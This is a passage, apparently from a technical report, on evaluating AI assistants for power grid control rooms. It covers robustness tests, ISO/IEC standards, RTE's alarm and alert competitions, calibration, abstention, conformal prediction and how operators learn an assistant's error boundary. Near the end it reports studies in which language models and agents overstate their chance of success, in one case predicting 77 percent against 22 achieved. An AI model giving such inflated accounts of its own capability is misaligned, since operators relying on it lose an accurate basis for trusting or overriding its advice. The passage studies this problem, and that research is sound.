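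All these measures need the undisturbed score beside them. Without it, the program that always recommends doing nothing would top the ranking.

### Measuring recovery

Tjhay and colleagues measure resilience separately. The natural quantities are the time performance takes to reach its lowest point, the time it then takes to return to normal, and the total reward lost in between. The last is the area between the two reward curves:

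*Area* = Σ(*r<sub>t</sub>* − *r′<sub>t</sub>*), summed from the start of the disturbance until recovery or the end of the observation period

Suppose the normal reward is 0.50 per five-minute step. After a disturbance, one agent's reward falls by 0.06 per step for three steps, to 0.32, and then rises by 0.03 per step for six steps until it is back to normal. The area between its reward and the normal level is 0.81. A second agent's reward drops at once to 0.41 and stays there for all nine steps, which also gives an area of 0.81. The first agent has recovered, but the second hasn't, and its area will keep growing until it does. A company that published only the area over those nine steps would make the two agents look equally resilient.

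Which agent is better depends on the grid. If a reward of 0.32 means that a line is about to trip, the first agent may recover too late.

### From samples to proofs

A disturbance test checks a sample of the errors that could occur. Formal methods try to prove a property for every input in a defined set, and the result is a proof, a counterexample or inconclusive. Part 2 (2023) of the ISO/IEC standards series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers their use.

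Two of the standard's properties closely match the grid measures. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when inputs vary over a given domain. A developer can ask whether the output stays the same under a fixed variation, or how large the variation can get before the output changes. For a grid assistant, a stability proof might show that no combination of errors up to 10 percent would change today's recommendation. The share of changed decisions measures stability on only a sample of those combinations. In the example with 100 readings, there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) ways to make each reading 10 percent too high or too low, so a sample could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

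Reachability is whether an agent, acting over many steps, can end up in a set of failure states, such as a blackout, or reach a set of goal states. Checking it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. If the environment involves chance, the result is a probability. The corresponding measure from sampled runs is the number of steps before grid failure, which is closer to what a grid company cares about than changed decisions are.

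ISO/IEC recommends stability where the expected answer is known to be similar across the domain. This limits its use for grids, because the condition holds for small sensor errors but not for the loss of a line.

A draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical testing. It would require developers to set a threshold before the test and to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. They would also have to test both single disturbances and meaningful combinations of them. The draft fills a gap in the method of Tjhay and colleagues, who leave thresholds to future work. Without a threshold, testers cannot say whether a reward loss of 12 percent is a pass or a fail.

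One of the draft's rules would count a system as robust if its performance drop is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, an assistant that falls from 98 to 90 percent would fail and one that falls from 60 to 58 percent would pass, even though the first still performs much better under disturbance. Adding a separate minimum for performance under disturbance would solve this problem.

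The draft would also limit testing reachability by sampling to systems with few possible outputs, and would require enough sequences to cover them. Some sequences that lead to failure may never come up in the sample, and their probability is hard to estimate. By that standard, a hundred successful four-week runs are useful evidence about a grid agent, but they don't establish that it can't cause a blackout, because it has thousands of possible actions even on medium-sized grids.

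### The AI4REALNET protocol

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has developed a common protocol for this kind of testing. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of the project up to September 2025, the protocol contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Perturbation agents built for each industry simulate cyberattacks and failures, and recovery metrics quantify resilience. The tests use Grid2Op for power, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. The protocol also covers human factors such as trust and workload.

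AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. The CORDIS summary gives no scores by scenario and reports only one comparison, without figures, in which an agent trained to imitate good solutions outperformed agents based on deep reinforcement learning. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Bessa, 2026), dates the integration of the software components to April 2026 and the last planned release to March 2027, when the project ends. The published evidence therefore lags well behind the protocol, whose main contribution so far is agreement on what to measure.

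Someone also has to decide in advance which of the 62 indicators count. If an assistant met every requirement but each indicator had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about three would fail on average. A supplier with a weak product could also advertise only the indicators on which it happened to do well.

### What MLEAP found in aviation

EASA commissioned its own research, the two-year MLEAP project, on how to produce such evidence. The consortium members were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which makes tools for checking AI systems. In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried out methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' radio instructions, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

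One aim was to guarantee generalisation by mathematically bounding how far a model's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on the data used to build it. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive.

A textbook bound helps to explain the difficulty. With probability 1 − *δ*, the gap between the two error rates is at most

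*ε* = √[(ln *H* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *H* is the number of different models that training could have produced. A model with 100 adjustable parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2<sup>3,200</sup> possible versions. With 100,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the gap is at most 10.5 percentage points. For 10,000 parameters, the same formula gives 105 points, which is no guarantee at all, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. Researchers have more refined bounds than this one, but large networks strain those too.

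Testing the finished model on fresh data avoids the problem, because *H* is then 1. With 1,000 test situations, the formula gives a gap of at most 4.3 points. This is one reason to prefer measurement to theory. But the guarantee covers only future situations drawn from the same mix as the test situations.

Galibert and colleagues found that most robustness properties can be verified only locally, around particular inputs, unless the system has few inputs, as in collision avoidance but not a national grid. They judged statistical methods suitable for assessing stability but not reachability, which they believe needs strong guarantees. This is stricter than the ISO/IEC draft, which allows sampling for reachability in small systems. Formal methods suit both properties but scale badly, so Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods.

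They also warn that technical scores may not reflect what the industry needs, and that an accuracy of, say, 95 percent means little without knowing how the 5 percent of errors are distributed.

### The capability profile

Those errors become visible when the developer reports results by scenario. A capability profile is a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each kind of disturbance. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) is an early example of the idea, as it examined the loss of each line separately. Its agent, trained against a simulated opponent, had a lower probability of an overload than a baseline agent for every line the opponent could attack. An average over all lines could have hidden a weak region of the grid.

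Suppose the developer of the invented grid assistant repeats three of the four scenarios with disturbed readings.

| Scenario | Accurate readings | Random faults | Worst-case changes up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| One line out of service | 94% | 91% | 78% |
| Storm, two lines out | 70% | 66% | 45% |

If the company requires 90 percent, random faults do not change the capability range, but worst-case tampering reduces it to normal operation only. The company therefore has to decide whether the assistant must withstand a capable attacker before it can state the range.

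A profile can also be adapted to conditions that differ from the test. The average success rate is the sum of each scenario's success rate *p<sub>k</sub>* multiplied by its share of situations *w<sub>k</sub>*:

average = Σ*w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>*

In a stormy month, normal operation might make up only 30 percent of situations and two-line storms 40 percent.

| Scenario | Success rate | Share in the test | Share in a stormy month |
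|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 98% | 60% | 30% |
| One line out of service | 94% | 25% | 25% |
| Storm, two lines out | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Missing measurements | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Average success | | 92.3% | 83.9% |

The average drops from 92.3 to 83.9 percent even though the assistant hasn't changed, and failures more than double, from 7.7 to 16.1 per hundred situations. The ISO/IEC draft treats this kind of shift as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women that performs differently when 80 percent of the speakers are men.

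A grid company can do this calculation without the developer's help, using its own records or a seasonal forecast. It can also work out what share of storms would make average success worryingly low. Each percentage point that moves from normal operation to storms lowers average success by 0.28 points, so the average falls below 90 percent once storms make up a little over 18 percent of situations.

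The calculation assumes that the success rate within each scenario stays the same. In a stormy month, the storms may also be worse than those in the test. If the success rate in storms fell from 70 to 60 percent, the average would be 79.9 percent. A developer can reduce this risk by splitting the storm row by severity, but each row would then have fewer test situations.

### What the tests leave out

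To fill in the storm row, the tester has to change the simulated grid and not just the readings, as the 2020 study did by disconnecting lines.

A simulated test can contain the same mistake as the assistant it is testing. If the simulator gives every line a fixed capacity, an assistant that ignores the effect of hot weather on capacity will pass. Real data can help reveal such mistakes. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) describes early work on testing methods for tasks such as forecasting congestion and detecting equipment faults. The work uses quality-checked measurements from real grids, supplemented by simulation, and measures each method's uncertainty and its sensitivity to shifts in the data.

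Grid2Op also carries out an agent's actions directly, whereas an operator can reject an assistant's advice. A test run may therefore end in a blackout that a person would have prevented, or succeed through an action that a person would have refused.

Wholly new situations are the hardest to deal with. A perturbation agent, even one that learns, can only make the kinds of change its designer allowed, and a profile has rows only for scenarios that someone thought to test. Suppose a solar storm induces stray currents in a grid whose assistant was tested on wind, ice and sensor faults. The company could treat this as a kind of storm and expect 70 percent, or as a measurement problem and expect 60, but it has no evidence for either figure.

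## Letting the system report its own limits

Suppose the solar storm arrives, though the developers never tested the assistant on one. During the storm, the assistant has information they lacked: the current readings, the remedies it has just simulated, and the line loadings each remedy would produce. If no remedy brings an overloaded line below its limit, the assistant can warn the operator, even if nobody foresaw a solar storm. Supporters of the third view want the assistant to estimate its chance of success in every case and warn the operator when that chance is low.

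They can also point out that a success rate for a whole scenario is of limited use in any one case. The invented assistant is right in 70 percent of two-line storms, but an operator during a storm needs to know whether the recommendation on the screen is one of the 30 percent that are wrong. A fixed boundary can't help with that, because it either allows all the storm advice, including the 30 wrong answers in the test, or blocks all of it, including the 70 right ones.

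In their review of the 2020 grid competition, Marot and colleagues describe a simulated week in which only the best agent survived an attack on a very high-voltage line, using a complex sequence of switching actions at seven substations. Soon afterwards it failed under a new attack that a human could most probably have handled. The opponent attacked only one line at a time, so a boundary based on the number of attacked lines would not have separated the success from the failure. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), a talk by the lead AI scientist at the French grid operator RTE, concludes that operators won't trust such an agent to run a grid alone, but might come to trust one that performs well enough and warns them when it risks failing.

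### The alarm competition

In the summer of 2021, RTE turned this idea into a competition that attracted 100 participants. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes its design and results. Each agent had to run about a third of a 118-bus test grid through 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. An opponent program disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. The new feature was an alarm that an agent could send for one of three regions of the grid when it had low confidence in its own actions.

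An agent that sent an alarm at every step would never miss a failure, and no operator would listen to it. The organisers therefore gave each agent an attention budget, a simple model of how much of the operator's attention it could still claim. With *α<sub>t</sub>* as the budget at step *t*, the rule is

*α<sub>t+1</sub>* = *α<sub>t</sub>* − 1 after an alarm, and otherwise *α<sub>t</sub>* + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

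A day has 288 steps, so the budget grows by 1.5 alarms a day. An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in a row, but then has to wait 16 hours before sending another.

A week without a blackout earned 100 alarm points. A blackout cost 200 points unless the agent had sent a relevant alarm, meaning one between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. Marot and colleagues considered a later alarm useless, because the operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier one too unselective. The ideal was 35 minutes. For a blackout with a relevant alarm, the score was

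100 × [1 − (*d*/25)<sup>2</sup>] × *F*

where *d* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the 35-minute mark, and *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right region and about 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 20 minutes before the blackout for the wrong region therefore earned 43 points. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* includes it, and the published scores fit the squared version.) The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total and the cost of operating the grid the other 70 percent. The paper's 2021 preprint gives the final leaderboard:

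| Agent | Total | Operation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Alarms account for 17 of the 30 points between first and fifth place, despite their smaller weight. But part of this gap reflects the operating results, because an agent that survived the week got full alarm points without having to raise an alarm.

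The winner, xd_silly, uses a neural network to predict quickly how an action would change the spare capacity on each line. It uses these predictions to explore sequences of up to four actions, then runs the most promising ones in the simulator. It raises an alarm only if no sequence relieves an existing overload. SupremaciaChina uses rules and simulation to pick from a list of proven actions, and doesn't plan ahead. It bases its alarms on rules that detect overloads and disconnected lines, and on a learned model that estimates how appropriate an alarm would be. SupremaciaChina used up its alarm budget faster and was unable to send an alarm 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for xd_silly.

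Both agents kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks that ended in a blackout, xd_silly sent a relevant alarm five times and SupremaciaChina four times. The scores imply that only one of these nine alarms named the right region. The timing was also partly luck, because in two of the weeks both agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another, later alarm if they could.

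In all three of the winner's misses, its best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count. Marot and colleagues note that such failures often directly follow a strong attack on a high-voltage line, so an agent that waits for an overload has almost no time to give a warning.

False alarms are harder to judge. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the days it kept the grid running. An operator who investigated every one would have been ready for five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, since a dangerous moment can pass without a blackout, but the scoring rule doesn't distinguish justified alarms from needless ones.

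Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules over 24 simulated months on two agents, one that never acted and an expert one that used extensive simulation to find remedies. A rule that sent an alarm whenever a line was out and another was overloaded gave a successful warning in 14 months for the passive agent but in only 10 for the expert one. The team improved the rule by simulating the loss of each line in advance, which raised the figures to 21 and 13. A passive agent fails for obvious reasons, while a capable one solves the obvious problems and fails on complicated ones, so improving an assistant can make its remaining failures harder to predict.

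### From alarms to alerts

The 2023 competition changed the question. An agent now had to state which lines it could not afford to lose in the next hour, before the opponent attacked any of them. This deals with the sudden failures that xd_silly missed, because the warning no longer has to wait for an overload. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a training reward that judges these alerts once per attack, with the following default points:

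| Outcome in the hour after the attack | Alert sent beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

Unlike the 2021 score, this reward directly penalizes a needless alert. It also implies a threshold of risk above which an agent should send one. If *p* is the probability of a blackout after the attack, the expected reward is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) for an alert and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* for silence, so an alert is the better choice when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. A grid company that wanted fewer warnings could raise this threshold by reducing the penalty for an unannounced blackout.

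RTE (2023) published an example agent that simulates the loss of each line the opponent can attack and sends alerts for the worst cases. RTE's scoring code (2023) gives operation a weight of 60 percent, alerts 25 percent and the use of renewable power 15 percent. According to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the company that won, its agent scored slightly lower than the runner-up on operation (61.5 against 61.9) and clearly lower on renewables (85 against 98). It won because it scored higher on alerts (61 against 49). The white paper explains how the agent chooses its actions but not how it decides when to send an alert, so other developers can't learn much from the result about designing alerts.

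A separate program can also learn to predict an agent's failures. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 failed runs by three agents and trained several models to classify a grid situation as safe or as 5, 15 or 25 minutes from failure. The best model, which combines many small decision trees, assigned the correct class 82 percent of the time. It distinguished safe situations from failing ones with 87 percent accuracy, and did equally well on a separate set of runs from the 2022 competition.

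The model's earliest warnings are its least reliable. For situations 25 minutes from failure, it predicted an average survival probability of 38 percent. Lehna and colleagues explain that a sudden attack can destabilise a grid that still looks healthy. The loss of one particular line caused about a tenth of the failed runs, and once it was lost, the agent could not prevent a blackout. A detector based on growing overloads will usually be late in such a case, whereas the 2023 type of alert can identify the line in advance.

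The 87 percent accuracy also comes from a test in which half of the situations were safe. If only 20 of every 1,000 heavily loaded situations led to failure, and the model were wrong 13 percent of the time on both safe situations and failures, it would catch about 17 of the 20 failures and raise about 127 false alarms. Only about one warning in eight would be right.

Developers are nevertheless building such detectors into control room tools. Bessa lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the alarm functions of AINETUS, the AI4REALNET project's grid assistant platform. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the platform is now available to users worldwide.

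### Calibrated confidence

An alarm reduces the assistant's estimate to a yes or a no. The assistant can instead show a confidence figure beside every recommendation and let the operator decide how to use it. These figures are calibrated if, for example, recommendations given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time.

To check calibration, a developer runs the assistant on test situations, groups them by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. The invented assistant might produce this table for its 1,000 situations:

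| Average stated confidence | Situations | Errors | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 97% | 300 | 11 | 96% |
| 90% | 120 | 24 | 80% |
| 80% | 80 | 37 | 54% |

The high figures are accurate and the low ones are much too optimistic. The average gap, weighted by the number of situations, is only 3.5 percentage points, but the gap is 26 points in the group where operators most need a realistic figure.

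A developer can correct this without retraining the assistant. The simplest way is to replace each figure with the success rate measured for its group, so that the screen shows 54 percent instead of 80. Another common method, temperature scaling, suits a neural network that gives each possible action *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

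The number *T*, called the temperature, is normally 1. If two actions score 4 and 2, the network then assigns 88 percent confidence to the higher-scoring one. At *T* = 2, this falls to 73 percent, but the order of the actions stays the same. The developer chooses the *T* that makes confidence best match the success rate on cases not used in training.

A useful confidence figure has to be lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, as well as calibrated. An assistant that showed 92.3 percent beside every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated on this test, since that is its overall success rate, but the figure wouldn't help an operator decide which recommendations to doubt.

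### Withholding advice

If confidence does separate right recommendations from wrong ones, the assistant can abstain, which means that it withholds a recommendation and passes the case to the operator. The developer sets a confidence threshold, and the assistant stays silent below it. A higher threshold lowers the error rate among the answers but also reduces their number. The table above gives four points on this trade-off:

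| Situations withheld | Answers given | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% |
| 80 least confident | 920 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 200 least confident | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 500 least confident | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

If the assistant withholds advice in the 200 situations where it is least confident, the remaining 800 answers contain 16 errors, a rate of 2 percent. The other 61 of the 77 errors are in the withheld cases. The strictest boundary considered earlier, which allowed no line out and no missing measurements, had the same error rate but left only 600 answers. Withholding by confidence leaves more because the assistant can still give advice in easy storms and withhold it on hard normal days.

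These figures are invented. The gain depends entirely on how well the system's confidence ranks the situations by likelihood of error. If confidence were unrelated to the errors, withholding 200 situations would remove only about 15 of the 77 errors, and the error rate on the rest would stay at 7.7 percent.

Operators still have to handle the 200 withheld cases. The assistant would have been right in 139 of them, or 69.5 percent, so, as with a declared boundary, withholding its advice helps only if operators would do better on their own. They also need time for the extra work. A control room with ten such situations a day would get two of them back, which is more than the 1.5 alarms a day that the 2021 competition allowed.

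A company can choose the threshold by comparing costs. If a wrong recommendation costs 20 times as much as passing a case to the operator, the assistant should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 20, that is, whenever its confidence is below 95 percent. This calculation needs calibrated confidence figures. A company that wants to withhold recommendations on the least confident fifth of cases needs only a good ranking of cases by confidence.

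### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A confidence figure usually comes from the same model that makes the recommendation, so a situation that leads to a wrong recommendation can also make the confidence figure wrong. Out-of-distribution detection adds a check that doesn't depend on the recommendation, by measuring how far the input is from the data used in development.

Checking each reading separately isn't enough. Take two parallel lines that usually carry similar loads. In the development data, both average 50 percent of their limits with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation is 0.9. A reading of 65 percent on both lines is ordinary, because they rise and fall together. A reading of 65 on one and 35 on the other is very strange, although each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. A measure called the Mahalanobis distance takes account of the correlation:

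*D*<sup>2</sup> = (*z*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*ρz*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>)

Here *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The distance is 1.5 for the first pair of readings and 6.7 for the second. The same calculation works for hundreds of readings at once. Developers can also apply it to a neural network's internal values, or train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

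The developer then has to decide how large a distance should trigger a warning. One option is the distance that 1 percent of the development data exceeds. With a check every five minutes, this would produce about three warnings on an ordinary day. A higher threshold would produce fewer warnings but miss more of the unusual cases.

An unfamiliar situation can be easy. Demand on a public holiday may be lower than anything in the data, yet the assistant may handle it easily because every line has spare capacity. By contrast, it gets 30 of every 100 cases wrong in the familiar two-line storms. Distance from the data is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence figure and works better as a second reason to abstain.

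### Conformal prediction

The system could also give an operator several options and state the probability that the right one is among them. GridOptions already offers a set of plans but doesn't quantify its uncertainty. Conformal prediction supplies this probability for any model that scores its options, even a badly calibrated one.

The developer first collects calibration cases that were not used in training and for which experts know the right action. The developer then scores how badly the model did on each case, for example by subtracting the confidence it assigned to the right action from 1. If the model assigned 70 percent confidence to the right action, the score is 0.3.

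Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the company wants the set to contain the right action 90 percent of the time. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. If it is 0.85, the assistant offers every action with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a confidence of at least 15 percent. In a new case with confidences of 50, 30, 12 and 8 percent, the operator sees the first two actions. In an easier case with confidences of 92, 5 and 3 percent, the operator sees only the first. The length of the list is itself a capability indicator, since a long list shows that the model can't narrow down the answer.

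The guarantee comes from counting. Together with the new case there are 100 cases, and if the new one resembles the others, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the assistant includes the right action with a probability of 90 percent. (Ties between scores can only raise this figure.)

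Exchangeability is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A storm can break it if the calibration cases come from calm days, and so can choosing those cases carelessly. For example, ninety-nine consecutive five-minute readings cover little more than eight hours, so they may all come from the same day.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent is an average over all situations. The set might contain the right action 95 percent of the time in the easy 85 percent of cases, and only 62 percent of the time in the rest. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for storms has to calculate a separate threshold from storm cases. The number of cases also limits the coverage a developer can ask for. With 99 cases, 99 percent coverage requires the largest score as the threshold, and any higher coverage would force the assistant to list every action.

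### Predicting success on a whole task

A recommendation can look good at the moment of decision and still fail an hour later. Researchers in robotics have therefore worked on systems that estimate their chance of completing a whole task, under names such as competency-aware learning and machine self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide the estimate into five factors. This table applies them to a grid assistant:

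| Factor | Question for a grid assistant |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How likely is the plan to meet the required standard? |
| Solver quality | Can the search method find a good plan for a problem like this? |
| Model quality | Does the simulated grid match the real one? |
| Alignment quality | Does the software's objective match what the operator wants? |
| Past experience | How well did the assistant do on similar tasks before? |

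For outcome assessment, a person sets the standard, for instance that every line must stay below its limit for the next two hours. The assistant then simulates its plan many times with different weather and demand. If 930 of 1,000 simulations meet the standard, the assistant estimates a 93 percent chance of success. With a stricter standard, such as keeping every line below 95 percent of its limit, the same plan might succeed in only 700.

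Solver quality concerns the planning method. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) develops a measure of solver quality and tests it on a simulated vehicle with different planning methods and environments. The measure behaved as intended in these tests.

Self-assessment is attractive to a grid company because nobody has to rate every scenario beforehand. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that an earlier method needed experts to assign confidence values to every situation the system might meet. The newer approach calculates these values from information the software already produces while solving the task.

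So far, however, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They say the other three factors pose fundamental difficulties. One of these, model quality, matters most in the heatwave example, where the assistant uses line limits that are too high for the weather. All 1,000 simulations would use the same wrong limits, and the estimate could still come out at 99 percent.

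A user can simply ask a large language model how likely it is to succeed at a task, without extra machinery. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, tending to give higher predictions for tasks they went on to solve than for those they failed.

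The same team then offered models a series of nine tasks. A model gained one dollar for each task it accepted and solved, and lost one dollar for each it accepted and failed. The team chose tasks of which a model could solve about half, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the tasks. Its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

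More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured the gap between models' predicted and actual success on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

The wording of the request also matters. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded on only 22 percent of tasks. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. Estimates made before the work began also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. A company using such a model as an assistant would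 do better to base its abstention threshold on measured results than on the model's stated confidence. If the model states 77 percent confidence on tasks it completes successfully 22 percent of the time, a threshold of 75 percent would not screen out any of them.

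## Building the operator's knowledge of the limits

An operator who knows where an assistant goes wrong can cope with a misleading confidence figure. If the invented grid assistant shows 80 percent beside its advice in a two-line storm, an operator who has watched it fail in such storms will discount the figure, but a newcomer probably won't. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that the operator and the assistant have to be robust together. A warning on a screen or in a manual does not protect an operator who hasn't understood it.

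A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the person. Let *a* be the assistant's success rate and *h* the operator's own. The operator accepts a share *s* of the right recommendations, rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones, and works out a new answer after each rejection. Then

team success = *as* + [*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*d*] × *h*

In two-line storms, the invented assistant is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose the operator alone would be right 65 percent of the time. An operator who accepts everything then gets 70 percent right, and one who spots every wrong recommendation gets 89.5 percent. One who spots half of the wrong ones but also rejects a seventh of the right ones gets 76 percent. The assistant is identical in all three cases. (The 89.5 percent is optimistic, because storms that defeat the software are probably hard for people too.)

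### Learning in both directions

Mussi and colleagues want operators to learn an assistant's limits by using it. They think operators also need to accurately understand the network, how their decisions affect colleagues, and their own habits. The operator develops this knowledge while the assistant adapts to the operator's corrections, a process they call co-learning. They think simple explanations require blind trust, and they prefer an assistant that lets people investigate.

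Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe how software could support this. Besides explaining its advice, it could let operators explore a problem, prompt them to reflect, or show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, an operator might suspect that the assistant's remedies fail more often on windy evenings. The software could retrieve past windy evenings that support or contradict this, and let the operator replay some of them in a simulator. It could also show that this operator rejects most advice at the end of night shifts, which would suggest tiredness rather than bad advice.

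So far this is mainly a research programme. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real examples of co-learning are rare and that there is little evidence on how transparency affects operators' performance.

Researchers at RTE had already proposed an assistant built around the operator's tasks. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) object to control rooms with dozens of screens, where operators have to connect alarms from separate programs themselves. They would replace the screens with "hypervision", a single interface that lists tasks, each with its priority, the time left, the relevant background and the possible actions with their expected effects. Operators can add or reorder tasks and tell the assistant what to remember, such as how long a line will be under maintenance.

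In one of their examples, such a list leaves the operator to judge how reliable a forecast is 90 minutes ahead. At 7:00, forecasts indicate a possible incident in one area at about 9:00, with three remedies available afterwards. A second incident may hit another area at about 8:30, and its only remedy is preventive, so the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. Acting now may be unnecessary or may weaken the first area, but waiting may leave it too late to prevent the second incident. To judge the forecast, the operator needs experience of how such forecasts turned out.

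Operators often don't get that experience because, as Marot and colleagues point out, control rooms do a poor job of tracking what happens after an action. They propose that the assistant report how the grid developed after each action. This may be the most valuable feature of the design, since operators need to know when an assistant has failed to learn where it fails.

### The error boundary

Some patterns of failure are much easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They expected people to learn a boundary more easily if it takes few conditions to describe and if the system always fails on one side of it and never on the other.

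They tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which an AI called Marvin advised workers on whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time. Workers could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. They had no way to judge the objects on their own, so their earnings depended on learning when Marvin erred.

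In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker first learned to reject advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter.

Workers earned less when the boundary consisted of two rules, such as "red squares or small circles", instead of one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. If each feature has two values, there are 12 possible rules that combine two features, such as "small and circle", when there are three features to choose from. With 100 features there are 19,800, too many for a grid operator to find the right one by trial and error.

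Workers had even more trouble with inconsistent failures. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, the share of workers who made the right choice rose towards 100 percent with practice, even if Marvin didn't fail on every such object. When it also erred on 15 percent of the other objects, the share stayed near 50 percent. The payments explain part of this. Accepting advice on those other objects was worth only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so workers had little to gain from trusting Marvin.

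Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems of equal accuracy can produce different team results. For example, two grid assistants might each be right in 923 of 1,000 situations. One fails whenever measurements from a certain substation are missing, which happens in 77 situations, and the other fails at random. An operator who knows the first assistant's weakness and solves 65 percent of those 77 cases gets about 973 right. With the second assistant, the operator does best by accepting every answer, which gets 923 right.

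A developer might therefore be better off with a slightly less accurate model that has a simpler error boundary, as Bansal and colleagues suggest. But failures may become harder to predict as models improve, since the more capable agent in the alarm experiments had less predictable failures. The game was also easier than work in a control room, because workers learned the result at once and had a button that was never wrong.

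### Teaching people where a model fails

Training can spare operators some of this trial and error. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for selecting the teaching cases. The method assumes that people handle a new case as they handled the most similar one they remember, and follow their first instinct when they remember none that is similar enough. It repeatedly adds the case that would most reduce the human-AI team's expected errors, along with a group of similar cases. The learner answers each case, sees whether the AI was right, studies what the similar cases have in common and writes down a lesson.

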